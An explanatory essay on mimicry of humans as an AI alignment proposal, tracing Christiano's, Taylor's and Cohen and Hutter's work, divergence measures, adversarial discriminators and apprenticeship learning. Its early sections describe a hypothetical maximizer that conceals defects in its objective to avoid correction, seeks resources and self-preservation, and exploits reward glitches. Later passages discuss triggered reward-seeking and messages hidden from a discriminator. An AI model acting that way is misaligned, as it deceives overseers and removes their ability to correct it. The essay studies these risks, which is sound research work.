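# Mimicry of human outputs as an AI alignment proposal, 2015 to 2017

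## The worry about maximizing AI and the first proposals to copy people

Mimicry, or human imitation, is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Developers would train a system to produce the output a particular human would produce in its place, ideally so well that nobody could tell the two apart. Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, worked out much of the idea on a blog in 2015. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, took it up in 2016. Both wanted an alternative to the design that most writers on long-term AI risk had in mind, a machine that has a goal and picks whatever actions best achieve it. Christiano doubted from early on that mimicry would work unaided, mainly because copying a person may be harder for a machine than doing the person's job. By 2017 Christiano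 used imitation mostly as one step in a larger scheme called amplification, which makes a stronger decision-maker by giving a human, or an imitation of one, more time and AI assistants.

### Why a maximizer looked dangerous

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, opens with the example of a team that wants an advanced system to generate plans for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team would be content with a plan to rent computing power and search efficiently through possible remedies, but would object to a plan to cover the land with robotic laboratories, which would run experiments very fast and do great harm to the biosphere.

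Suppose the team has told the system to maximize the probability that a cure exists within ten years. Both plans raise that probability, and the laboratories raise it more. The objective contains no term for the biosphere, so the harm doesn't lower the second plan's score, and the system chooses it. The objective also has no stopping point. If a thousand laboratories bring the probability to 99%, another thousand might bring it to 99.5%, which is still an improvement. This is open-ended maximization, which means choosing actions to push some measure of the world as high as possible, with no level that counts as enough.

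Computers, electricity and money would help the system with this task, as they do with nearly any other. Staying switched on would help too, because the system can't design experiments while it is off. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2014 that a sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task".

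The same reasoning applies to resistance to correction. If the team notices the missing term and prepares to rewrite the objective, the system still ranks its options by its current objective. The rewrite scores poorly because it would mean fewer laboratories and a lower chance of a cure. Plans in which the team never finds the defect, or finds it too late, therefore score higher. Taylor and colleagues conclude that a learner aware of the situation has a natural incentive to conceal defects in its objective. The system need not be malicious, only able to foresee the rewrite and compare its consequences.

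Adding the biosphere to the objective still leaves something else out. Taylor and colleagues report that attempts to write down "cure the disease without doing anything drastic" usually turn out, on inspection, to reward some other behaviour nobody wanted. More capability makes this worse. A program that learns a video game by maximizing its score may find a glitch that yields enormous scores, and it will then exploit the glitch and ignore the game. A weaker program might never find the glitch and would then play more or less as its designers hoped.

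The force of this argument depends on how powerful the system is assumed to be. A weak maximizer has the same incentives as a powerful one but can do little to act on them. In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein considered a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. They expected such a system to be able to develop its own tools and strategies for exerting control, as humans have done. In 2015 the case for this rested mostly on reasoning, supported by small demonstrations like the game glitches. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-authored, treated wrong objectives as a practical problem and one source of accidents in ordinary machine learning. One could accept its account of accidents without accepting the forecast about superhuman systems.

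### Learning from a person

The alternatives to a hand-written goal all use a human as the source of instruction, but differ in what they take from that person. Telling them apart takes a few terms from machine learning.

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A chess program's policy, for instance, gives a move for every position the program might face. A reward is a number the system receives based on how well it did, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible. In a video game the reward is usually the score, so the system can learn to exploit glitches that raise it.

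Imitation learning does not require developers to specify a number for the AI to maximize. They record what a person did in many situations and train a policy to do the same. For example, a car can learn to steer from camera footage and a driver's steering movements, without anyone defining good driving.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers from a record of someone's behaviour what reward the person seems to have been pursuing, then learns a policy that pursues it. Taylor and colleagues cite autonomous helicopters that reached human-level performance with such methods. But they doubt that the approach scales safely, because it treats the demonstrator as optimizing a reward, and real demonstrators are often irrational or ill-informed.

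At each step, an approval-directed agent takes the action its overseer would rate highest. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote this as choosing the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), which is how good the human operator would consider the action on reflection. An assistant built this way reschedules a meeting because its user would approve of rescheduling it. The agent still maximizes something, but that quantity is a person's opinion of its next action, whereas the Parkinson's system maximized an outcome ten years in the future.

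In the Parkinson's example, an imitator trained on the lead scientist drafts the plan the scientist would have drafted. An inverse reinforcement learning system uses earlier projects to estimate what the scientist cares about, and may then search for the plan that maximizes it. If the estimate leaves out the biosphere, the search leads again to the robotic laboratories. An approval-directed agent proposes the plan the scientist would rate highest, which may be one the scientist could never have invented. This is an advantage over copying, but the plan may merely look good to the scientist.

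Christiano compared imitation with approval-direction more than once. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* argues that approval-direction suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and that imitation suits very powerful ones, which can copy a person. Christiano expected practical systems to fall between the two, strong enough in some respects to manipulate a user but too weak in others to imitate one. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, Christiano wrote that approval-direction has "extremely diluted" versions of the usual safety concerns and that imitation avoids them altogether. Christiano was nonetheless more optimistic about approval-direction, because machines do tasks in inhuman ways and forcing them to work like humans handicaps them.

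The boundary between inverse reinforcement learning and imitation is less sharp than their definitions suggest. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published a method that alternates between finding a reward function that separates the expert's behaviour from every strategy the learner has tried so far and training the learner to do well by that function. Christiano pointed out in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that the "reward" here amounts to a test for telling expert from machine. The learner can never outperform the expert, and it picks up every quirk of the demonstration that the test can measure. So a system is a worrying kind of maximizer if it pushes the inferred reward beyond anything the person achieved, not merely because it contains a reward function.

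### How much machine learning already copied people

Christiano (2016) argued in *How common is imitation?* that imitation was a dominant way of training AI systems, though people did not usually describe it in those terms. Object recognition systems copy the humans who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy human translators, and voice transcription systems copy human transcribers. Taylor and colleagues say much the same of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Imitation might still have looked like a niche to a reader in 2015, because few researchers said they worked on it.

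Christiano named two exceptions. The larger is reinforcement learning, where a system learns to maximize a reward. Outside very simple and well-defined domains, researchers had trouble defining a reward that produced the behaviour they wanted. They therefore put serious effort into engineering rewards and took some interest in imitation. The other exception is game-playing AI, which optimizes an objective set by the rules of the game, although Christiano mentioned a then-recent result on playing Go by copying experts. Christiano remarked that these exceptions "loom large" for people who work on AI control, which may explain why so much of their writing assumed a maximizer.

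The observation gives the proposal only limited support, because a system that labels photographs copies a pool of anonymous workers on a task with a short list of permitted answers, while the proposal asks for a copy of one person's judgment on questions with an enormous range of possible answers. Christiano was making a claim about risk and did not say that the first shows the second to be feasible. He argued that as developers scale up training of this kind, the problem to expect is that it stops working and they replace or supplement it with something else. Much of this has since happened with large language models. Their developers first train them to predict text, most of it written by people, and then add reinforcement learning to get abilities and habits that prediction did not supply.

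### Measuring how good a copy is

People are not perfectly predictable, so an imitator has to match a spread of possible behaviours and not a single one. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which says how badly one probability distribution predicts samples from another. For a person's distribution P and an imitator's distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) ),

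where the sum runs over every possible output x. The result is in bits, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree exactly.

Take a person who answers a certain question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and an imitator that answers each way half the time. The "yes" term is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5), about 0.76. The "no" term is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), about −0.23. They add up to 0.53 bits. If P and Q change places the answer is 0.74 bits, so the order matters. It matters much more for a second imitator, one that always answers "yes":

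| Imitator | D(person‖imitator) | D(imitator‖person) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" half the time | 0.53 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Always "yes" | infinite | 0.15 bits |

The second imitator gets the worst possible score on the first measure, because it gave probability zero to something the person sometimes does. On the second measure it easily beats the coin-flipper, because everything it does is something the person does often. A machine that cannot reproduce some of what a person does is in the same position, so whether it counts as a hopeless copy or a decent one depends on which measure its designers chose.

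Taylor's Arbital page *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a training method, which Taylor called retrodiction, that corresponds to the first column. It scores an imitator by the logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to the human's actual answer. Averaged over many answers, this score ranks imitators in the same order as D(person‖imitator).

### Who wrote what, and when

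Many of the posts are now easiest to find as copies on Arbital, a site for explanatory writing, where the dates can be months later than first publication. Christiano published his originals on the blogging platform Medium, supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk.

Christiano proposed approval-direction first, in late 2014, judging by *Abstract approval-direction* (Medium, 28 November 2015), which places the original proposal about a year earlier. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, published on 19 September 2015, addresses an obstruction to direct imitation that Christiano set out in *Against mimicry*, so *Against mimicry* is probably slightly older. *Against mimicry* introduces the copycat, an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its appeal is that it never does anything its user would not do. Christiano found the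 approach more sensible than it first appears but concluded that it is seriously flawed. In the index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which lists 41 posts, "In defense of maximization" comes just before *Against mimicry*. *How common is imitation?* was posted on Arbital on 4 February 2016 and may have appeared on Medium earlier.

Others were developing similar ideas. On 9 October 2015 Stuart Armstrong, in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, revised an earlier plan that had used a whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of someone's brain, to define what a safe output looks like. Armstrong now thought a chatbot with a huge stock of human responses would be enough for short outputs. Christiano replied with a simpler scheme, in which the AI produces outputs, a human occasionally produces one too, and the AI is trained until an evaluator cannot tell which is which. *The AI That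 Pretends To Be Human* builds on Armstrong's suggestion and proposes nearly the same scheme as Christiano's, with a second AI as the judge. Christiano told its author that the idea was good but not new.

Taylor's Arbital pages followed in 2016. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* covers both retrodiction and adversarial training, in which the imitator is scored on how well it fools a discriminator, a system that judges whether an output came from the human or the imitator. The MIRI agenda came out the same year, after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It lists "robust human imitation" second among eight research topics, and its acknowledgments credit Christiano as a strong influence on that problem. Over 2016 and 2017, Christiano's posts turned to amplification, where an imitator can compress a slow group of humans and assistants into one fast system.

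The dispute over whether copying people is safe continued long after that. A 2019 LessWrong thread, *Just Imitate Humans?*, referred readers back to the Arbital pages. In November 2025, Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* answered six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. The oldest was Eliezer Yudkowsky's, from 2008, and another was Christiano's own, from 2016.

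## The argument that a copy never does what its user would not do

Christiano's copycat predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does it. "In its situation" needs explaining, because no user has ever been a computer program and no one knows what they would do as one. *Against mimicry* explains the phrase by imagining that the user operates the AI's outputs by remote control, sending the same motor commands or typing into the same text channel as the AI would, while still pursuing their own interests. The copycat has to predict what the user would send.

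The user usually has information that the AI lacks. Christiano's reply was that the predictor can work with what it has, and predict the user's behaviour from the AI's own sensor readings. Write *o* for those readings, *z* for everything else the user knows, and *a* for an output. A perfect copycat then chooses *a* with probability

P(a | o) = Σ P(z | o) · P(a | o, z),

where the sum runs over every possible *z*. In words, it averages the user's behaviour over the things the AI can't see.

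Because of this averaging, even a perfect copycat can cause accidents that its user would not. Suppose the user steers a robot through an office full of closed doors. The user waits whenever they hear somebody behind a door, which happens at 30% of doors. A perfect copycat also opens 70% of the doors and waits at 30%, but the robot has a camera and no microphone, so it can't tell which doors to wait at. At 21% of doors (0.3 × 0.7), it opens the door on somebody. Giving the robot a microphone would fix this, and so would making the user work from the camera alone.

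Another early objection was that the user may be bad at the job. Robot controllers already perform movements that a person with a joystick could hardly manage, and Christiano expected the gap to grow. He suggested copying a person who has help. One AI handles the basic motions, the person combines them into a complex task, and a second AI learns from the result. Christiano later built amplification on this idea. Because the second AI copies a person working with an AI, the AI that helps the person has to be safe too.

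Predicting how a person would solve a problem also seems inefficient compared with solving it directly. Christiano answered that the predictor can use ordinary problem-solving methods. For example, a planning algorithm can help it guess which plan a sensible person would follow. This makes prediction less inefficient, but it also puts a planner inside the predictor, and people later disagreed about whether such a planner could come to pursue goals of its own.

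### From matching the user to avoiding catastrophe

The safety argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In every situation the system meets, its output matches what the user would have sent.
2. The user would not cause a catastrophe from that position.
3. So the system will not cause a catastrophe.

If the premises hold, the argument rules out most of the dangers of the maximizer in the Parkinson's example. The lead scientist would not cover the land with robotic laboratories, so a copy of the scientist won't either. The copy also won't hide defects in its objective from the team, unless the scientist would. Nobody has to define a catastrophe or list the forbidden plans. Christiano considered this way of excluding disasters exceptionally simple, robust and easy to understand.

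The argument does not rule out anything the user might do, including careless mistakes, rudeness and fraud. Christiano acknowledged this when he wrote that the copycat won't plot to seize control of the world "unless that's what you would do in its place". A faithful copy would also have ordinary human ambitions. Scientists apply for larger grants and object to being fired, and a copy of one would do the same, though on a human scale.

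Because people are unpredictable, the first premise has to be about probabilities. A perfect copy causes disasters at the same rate per decision as its user would. If a careful user makes a disastrous mistake once in a million decisions, a copy that makes a billion decisions will make about a thousand of them.

Cohen and Hutter defend a narrower conclusion, that an advanced imitator would very likely not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept its extinction. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from any human, so it would be a very poor imitator. They conclude that anyone who predicts this outcome has to show, step by step, how training a system to be indistinguishable from a human could go so wrong.

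Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turned the argument into a theorem. Their imitator weights possible models of the human by how plausible they are given what the human has done so far, and drops those with too little weight. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it, so it acts only in ways that all the remaining models allow. Where the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the human to choose and learns from the choice.

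A simulation illustrates this with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client quits once the choices clearly stop following the client's preferred pattern, which the human agent always gets right. At one point the remaining models gave one recommendation probabilities between 11% and 44%, and the imitator used the lowest. Over 20 runs of roughly 12,300 recommendations each, the imitator consulted the agent about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

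The theorem states that an event that would be extremely unlikely if the human acted the whole time is also unlikely when the imitator acts. The imitator has zero probability of doing something the human would never do, apart from a small chance that it has dropped the correct model. But the bound is very weak for events that are merely rare, because it shrinks only with the cube of a logarithm. With the travel agency's numbers, the bound is uninformative unless the human's chance of causing the event is below one divided by a number with more than 10^19 digits. The imitator did much better in the simulation than the theorem guarantees.

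The theorem also assumes that the correct model of the human is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many settings. And it assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. Real clients may respond differently if they find out that software has been writing to them.

In new situations, the argument is weaker for an imitator that never asks for help. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that two descriptions can fit everything a person has done so far. One is "acts like this person". The other is "acts like this person until a certain new event, then does whatever earns the most reward". If the event is simple to describe, the added clause takes only a little extra code, so a predictor that prefers simple explanations still has to give the second description some weight. More data from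 familiar situations doesn't help rule it out, because both descriptions predict that data equally well.

A predictor used alone will seldom take an action to which it gives a small probability. The danger grows when developers train the predictor further to seek reward, as they do with leading language models, even though they penalize the system's KL divergence from the original predictor. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of one in a thousand to a high-reward action that the person would never take. An agent that takes the action incurs a penalty of log₂(1000), or about 10 bits. If developers could measure the divergence from the person directly, the penalty would be infinite. With the language model Mixtral as the predictor, Cohen and colleagues found that an agent exploited the predictor's tendency to give simple behaviours some probability. They describe the result as bad but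 not catastrophic. The safety argument for a copy therefore doesn't automatically apply to a system that starts as a copy and then learns to seek reward.

### Whether the user can be trusted in that position

Even a perfect copy would do whatever its user would do under strange conditions. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, described the weaknesses that might appear there in two posts from December 2018, calling them "human safety problems". Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and attackers can design inputs that fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be any more robust. In Dai's view, people probably behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations, and often behave badly outside it.

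One of Dai's examples is a game on a very powerful computer in which a species of seemingly sentient creatures has evolved by accident. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down. The answer might change if the player saves the game first with no plan to resume it, or if an identical copy is running elsewhere. Gut feeling developed in a world without such questions, so Dai didn't trust it to answer them. Refusing to shut anything down isn't a safe default either, since it could waste resources that might do more good if used another way.

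Dai worried that even a helpful AI could harm people by accident. It could give them power faster than their moral development can keep up, offer them new entertainments they can't resist, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Other people's AIs could do such things on purpose. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage, because an attacker can easily check whether the target has adopted the desired values, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

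One reply was that people can reason about what they know and so notice when a situation is beyond their competence. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, but thought that both can fail at once, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. Dai suggested that Nazism and cults might be examples of people already exploiting this weakness in others. A copy would be more vulnerable than its user, because an attacker with access to it could try one argument after another on fresh copies until one worked.

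Michael Cohen started the thread *Just Imitate Humans?* with a proposal to collect data from households of people who take turns at a computer, then run imitations of them. Dai called the idea "definitely worth investigating further" but raised the same worry about imitation, asking what would happen if an imitation realized that its childhood memories were invented, or if one that managed other imitations developed ambitions to take over the world.

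Cohen took these possibilities seriously but thought them minor compared with the usual forecasts of AI catastrophe. Cohen didn't expect everyone to end up dead if the people in the data were well adjusted, however strange things became for the copies. Cohen's design also calls in the real humans whenever the system expects to learn a lot from their answer, so the question is whether those humans would panic or try to seize power when called in. Cohen added that operators could restrain copies by controlling their rewards and the information they receive. Dai replied that holding so much power could corrupt the operators.

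Consulting the real humans is a good remedy for wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations. It helps less with Dai's main worry, because those humans can be confused or manipulated too. Their situation also differs somewhat from the copy's. How someone behaves during an hour of work before going home provides little evidence about how that person would behave after a year of nothing but work, or with control over a large part of the economy.

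In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one commenter agreed that imitators are probably safe but thought the paper gave the wrong reason. The commenter argued that nobody has taken control of all humanity because nobody has been able to, so there is "zero data" on what people would do if they could. A defender of the paper replied that most people lose interest in more power after a certain point, and that someone who received $10 million would do better to invest it than to take big risks in pursuit of $10 trillion. The defender also doubted that many people would choose extinction even with total control, since they would lose everyone whose praise they might want. The first commenter was also fairly confident that few people would choose extinction, but would be surprised if fewer than 10% wanted to take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance.

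I'd be less willing than Cohen and Hutter to run inability and unwillingness together.

The two reasons apply to different systems. If a copy has no more power than its user, it cannot take over the world because the user cannot. If the copy runs faster, or has assistants or many duplicates, the argument has to rest on the user's motives. There is much better evidence that users lack a motive to cause extinction, which hardly anyone wants, than that they lack a motive to establish a tyranny, which people have often attempted on a smaller scale.

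Another commenter objected that some people do want mass death, including religious terrorists and radical environmental activists. The defender answered that such groups won't be the ones training the most powerful models, and that calling for extinction is very different from being willing to cause it. The first point is only about who will build these models, so it gives no reason to think imitation is safe regardless of who uses it. The premise that the user would not cause a catastrophe depends on who the user is, and developers can make it more likely to be true only by choosing carefully whom to copy.

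### Copying the behaviour or copying the goals

The argument also depends on how literally the system copies. In apprenticeship learning, an expert defines a goal by demonstrating how to achieve it. Christiano distinguished a liberal version of this approach from a conservative one in *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*.

A liberal learner tries to infer the expert's actual goals and pursue them. To do this, it needs initial assumptions about what people might want, a model of the expert's constraints and mental limits, and a way to combine the goals that remain plausible after the demonstrations. It may act quite differently from the expert.

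A conservative learner tries to do at least as well as the expert by the standard of every preference function *U* in some large class:

E[U(learner)] ≥ E[U(expert)] for every U in the class.

This forces the learner to imitate closely. If the class contains one function that rewards arriving earlier and another that rewards arriving later, it can satisfy both only by arriving, on average, when the expert does. Christiano also considered versions in between, such as a conservative learner with stronger assumptions about what the expert might prefer.

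Suppose an assistant has watched its user book train tickets for a year, and the user always chooses a train that arrives an hour before the meeting. A conservative assistant books the early train. A liberal one might conclude that the user wants to be punctual and overestimates delays, and book a train 40 minutes later. If that conclusion is right, the user gets more sleep, but if the user likes having a quiet hour to prepare, the later train takes away 40 minutes of it.

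Someone who values the quiet hour and plans perfectly books the same trains as someone who only wants to be punctual and misjudges delays, so even ten more years of bookings wouldn't distinguish them. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano argued that a system meant to outperform people has to model their mistakes, and that treating behaviour as a mixture of good and bad decisions gives no guidance on how to separate the two. This difficulty remains even with unlimited data. In *Learn policies or goals?*, he doubted that anyone would find the "right" answer soon, or that there is one.

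A wrong guess about train tickets wastes an hour, but in the Parkinson's example a liberal learner might attribute the scientist's modest plans to a small budget when the scientist was also trying to protect the biosphere. It could then return to the plan for robotic laboratories, believing the scientist would have built them with more money. The safety argument assumes that the learner's output matches the user's. It therefore covers only conservative copying, because a liberal learner is designed to depart from the user's behaviour whenever it calculates that the user got something wrong.

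Christiano was unwilling to trust inferred values to judge behaviour wildly different from the expert's, and so reasoned from the conservative version. Its drawback is that the AI can do a task only if a human can already do it in substantially the same way. The conservative assistant will also keep booking the early train after a new timetable has made it pointless, until the user changes the habit. Christiano expected the difficulty with apprenticeship learning to be performance, whereas with most approaches to AI control it is keeping a system's behaviour as intended while the system becomes more capable.

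Even the conservative guarantee depends on what the learner copies. Christiano assumed a classifier for distinguishing the human's performance from the AI's. If the learner copies whole games of chess, and the classifier can distinguish wins from losses, the learner has to win about as often as the expert. Single moves are harder, because a classifier that easily recognizes a winning game may not be able to recognize a good move. Christiano suggested having the expert explain each move, so that the classifier could evaluate the reasons along with the move.

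## Indistinguishability from a human as judged by a discriminator

The safety argument requires the system's output to match the user's, so developers need a way to measure the match. Retrodiction works only if the imitator can calculate how likely it was to give the human's answer, and some imitators can't. For those, developers can instead train a discriminator to compare the imitator's answers with the human's.

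Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced this method with image generators in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Such a pair of programs is now called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. They likened the imitator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side improving until the fakes are indistinguishable from real money. Christiano adapted the method in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, which calls the human Hugh, the imitator Arthur and the discriminator Eva.

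### The adversarial game

Suppose an imitator is learning to answer a manager's email. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The manager answers some emails, and the imitator answers emails of the same kind.
2. The discriminator receives the answers without their authors' names. For each one it outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the manager wrote it.
3. The training program compares these estimates with the truth and adjusts the discriminator to make them more accurate.
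4. The program then adjusts the imitator so that its answers get higher estimates.

Neither the imitator nor the discriminator should get far ahead of the other. A discriminator that confidently rejects everything gives the imitator almost no indication of which changes would help, so Goodfellow and colleagues used a slightly different formula early in training. An imitator that trains too long against an outdated discriminator may start producing nearly the same output every time.

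Let P be the manager's distribution over answers, Q the imitator's, and D(x) the discriminator's estimate for answer x. Both sides are playing over one quantity:

V = E[log₂ D(x)] for x from P + E[log₂(1 − D(x))] for x from Q.

The discriminator's updates push V up and the imitator's push it down. (Goodfellow and colleagues used natural logarithms, but base 2 gives results in bits.) For any fixed imitator, the best possible discriminator is

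D*(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)).

This is the correct probability that the manager wrote x, if half of all the answers are the manager's. With this discriminator in place, V equals −2 + 2·JS(P, Q), where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it, take the average M of the two distributions, and then average the KL divergences of P from M and of Q from M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

Against an ideal discriminator, the imitator minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its output distribution and the human's. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and never exceeds 1 bit.

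Take again the person who answers "yes" 90% of the time. For the imitator that flips a coin, M is 70% "yes" and 30% "no". D(P‖M) comes to 0.168 bits and D(Q‖M) to 0.126, which average 0.147. The same calculation for two other imitators gives:

| Imitator | D*("yes") | D*("no") | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Best discriminator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" half the time | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 bits | 70% |
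| Always "yes" | 0.47 | 1 | 0.05 bits | 55% |
| "Yes" 90% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |

The imitator that always answers "yes" scores much better than the coin-flipper, although it would rank last under retrodiction. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) makes the general point that a generator trained against an ideal discriminator is not maximizing likelihood, which is what retrodiction rewards. The difference matters for safety if the rare answer is the important one. For example, if each "no" is a refusal to approve a dangerous purchase, an imitator that approves everything still scores quite well on the adversarial measure.

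### Indistinguishable by which tests

No real discriminator is ideal. It is a program of limited size that has seen a limited number of examples, and it can detect only some differences. A precise criterion therefore has to name the tests. An imitator is indistinguishable from a human relative to a class of tests, with tolerance ε, if every test T in the class satisfies

| Pr(T outputs "human" for the human) − Pr(T outputs "human" for the imitator) | ≤ ε.

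In the example, the test "call it human if the answer is yes" labels 90% of the person's answers and 50% of the coin-flipper's as human. The gap is 0.4, so the test identifies the source correctly 70% of the time when half the answers come from each. In the extreme case, where the class contains every possible test and ε is zero, the two distributions must be exactly equal.

A small class of discriminators can miss large differences. Suppose the person says "no" to every tenth request, and the imitator says "no" to a random 10%. Tests that look at one answer at a time can't do better than chance, but tests that look at fifty in a row will nearly always tell the two apart, because only the person's refusals are evenly spaced.

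A low score in the adversarial game can mean that the imitator has become a good copy or that the discriminator has failed to learn what distinguishes it from a human. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that an imperfect discriminator gives only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For example, any discriminator that is practical to train may be unable to detect messages hidden in the imitator's output.

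In Christiano's version, the discriminator sees one output from the human and one from the imitator and guesses which is which. The imitator scores 1 when the guess is wrong and −1 when it is right, so a perfect copy averages zero. Christiano assumed that the discriminator could tell success at the task from failure, since otherwise an imitator could fail at the task and still pass as human. He also assumed that it could recognize catastrophic consequences. The human would almost never cause these, so the discriminator would take them as evidence of the imitator, and a catastrophic output would nearly always score −1. Operators could also discard any output that the discriminator attributed to the imitator.

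The tolerance limits how well this protects against rare disasters. A copy that matches the human except for one catastrophe in a million decisions has a gap of one in a million. Even a discriminator that recognizes every catastrophe would raise its overall accuracy only from 50% to 50.00005%. Training would have to include a very large number of decisions, or deliberately seek out the dangerous ones, before the difference affected the imitator. Screening each output before anyone acts on it avoids this problem, provided the discriminator recognizes the catastrophe in time.

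The Turing test also measures whether a judge can tell a machine from a person, but its judge is a human holding a written conversation, who isn't retrained after each mistake. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time without those instructions. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, 23% of the time.

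GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, with participants judging it to be the human 73% of the time. They would have chosen a perfect copy of a human half the time, so the result also shows that the model's conversations were distinguishable from a human's. A discriminator that reversed every participant's verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The model was also not copying anyone in particular, and five minutes of chat covers few of the situations that matter to the safety argument.

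Tests of human likeness also differ from tests of ability. An article from Harvard about Turing-style tests on six tasks points out that a human-like system should make the same mistakes people make, whereas ordinary benchmarks reward correct answers. A discriminator penalizes an imitator for being noticeably better than the human as well as for being worse.

### The same game in apprenticeship learning

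The idea of training a system against a classifier is older than GANs. Abbeel and Ng wanted to teach a program to drive without writing down a reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), they wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. They assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, but they did not need to know the weights.

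For each driving strategy, the method calculates how much of each feature it accumulates on average over a whole drive, with later moments counting for less. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find weights under which the expert outscores every strategy found so far, by the widest possible margin.
2. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the strategy that scores highest under those weights, and add it to the collection.

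*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* matches each part of apprenticeship learning to a player in Christiano's game. The expert is the human, the reinforcement learning algorithm that searches for a new strategy is the imitator, and the algorithm that finds the weights is the discriminator. That last algorithm is a support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two groups of points.

Christiano also explained that the discriminator has to train against all of the imitator's past strategies, because if it responds only to the latest one, the two programs can cycle indefinitely. In the yes-or-no example, a discriminator trained on the coin-flipper gives "yes" the higher estimate, and an imitator that fully exploits this switches to always answering "yes". The next discriminator is trained only on "yes" answers from the imitator, so it attributes every "no" to the human. The imitator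 then switches to always answering "no", the discriminator adapts again, and the imitator goes back to "yes".

If the discriminator trains on the whole history instead, it favours "yes" while "yes" makes up less than 90% of the imitator's past answers, and "no" when it makes up more. The share of "yes" answers settles at 90%, and an imitator that picks one of its past strategies at random matches the person, even though no single strategy does. Abbeel and Ng's program can likewise choose one strategy from its collection at the start of each drive, with probabilities that bring the averages close to the expert's.

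The guarantee follows from those averages. Suppose the expert's averages on two features are 0.80 and 0.10, and the learner's are 0.77 and 0.14. The distance between these two pairs of averages is 0.05. The learner's total score is then within 0.05 of the expert's under any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Nobody has to know the expert's weights, because the learner does about as well as the expert under all such weights. Abbeel and Ng also proved that the method stops after a limited number of rounds, which depends on the number of features and on ε.

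The guarantee depends on the list of features. If passengers care about sudden braking and braking isn't on the list, a learner can match the expert on every listed feature and still give an uncomfortable ride. Abbeel and Ng showed that the loss is small when the listed features nearly account for the true reward, but the designer has to know that they do. In the adversarial game, the features define the class of tests. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) makes the same criticism of this family of methods. Unless the class contains the expert's true objective, a learner can do at least as well as the expert by every standard in the class without behaving like the expert.

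### Whole plans and single steps

Abbeel and Ng's averages are taken over whole drives, and the guarantee weakens when a system copies single steps. To recognize a bad step, the discriminator would need to predict what might follow from it, which may be as hard as planning.

Even recognizable mistakes are hard to detect one step at a time. Suppose a copy plays Go exactly like an expert, except that it makes an obvious blunder on 1% of its moves. A discriminator that sees single moves can correctly identify the player at most 50.5% of the time. Over a hundred moves, the copy has a 63% chance of blundering at least once, so a discriminator that sees whole games can be right about 82% of the time. If each blunder loses the game, the copy is a far worse player than the expert, even though the difference has little effect on training that judges single moves.

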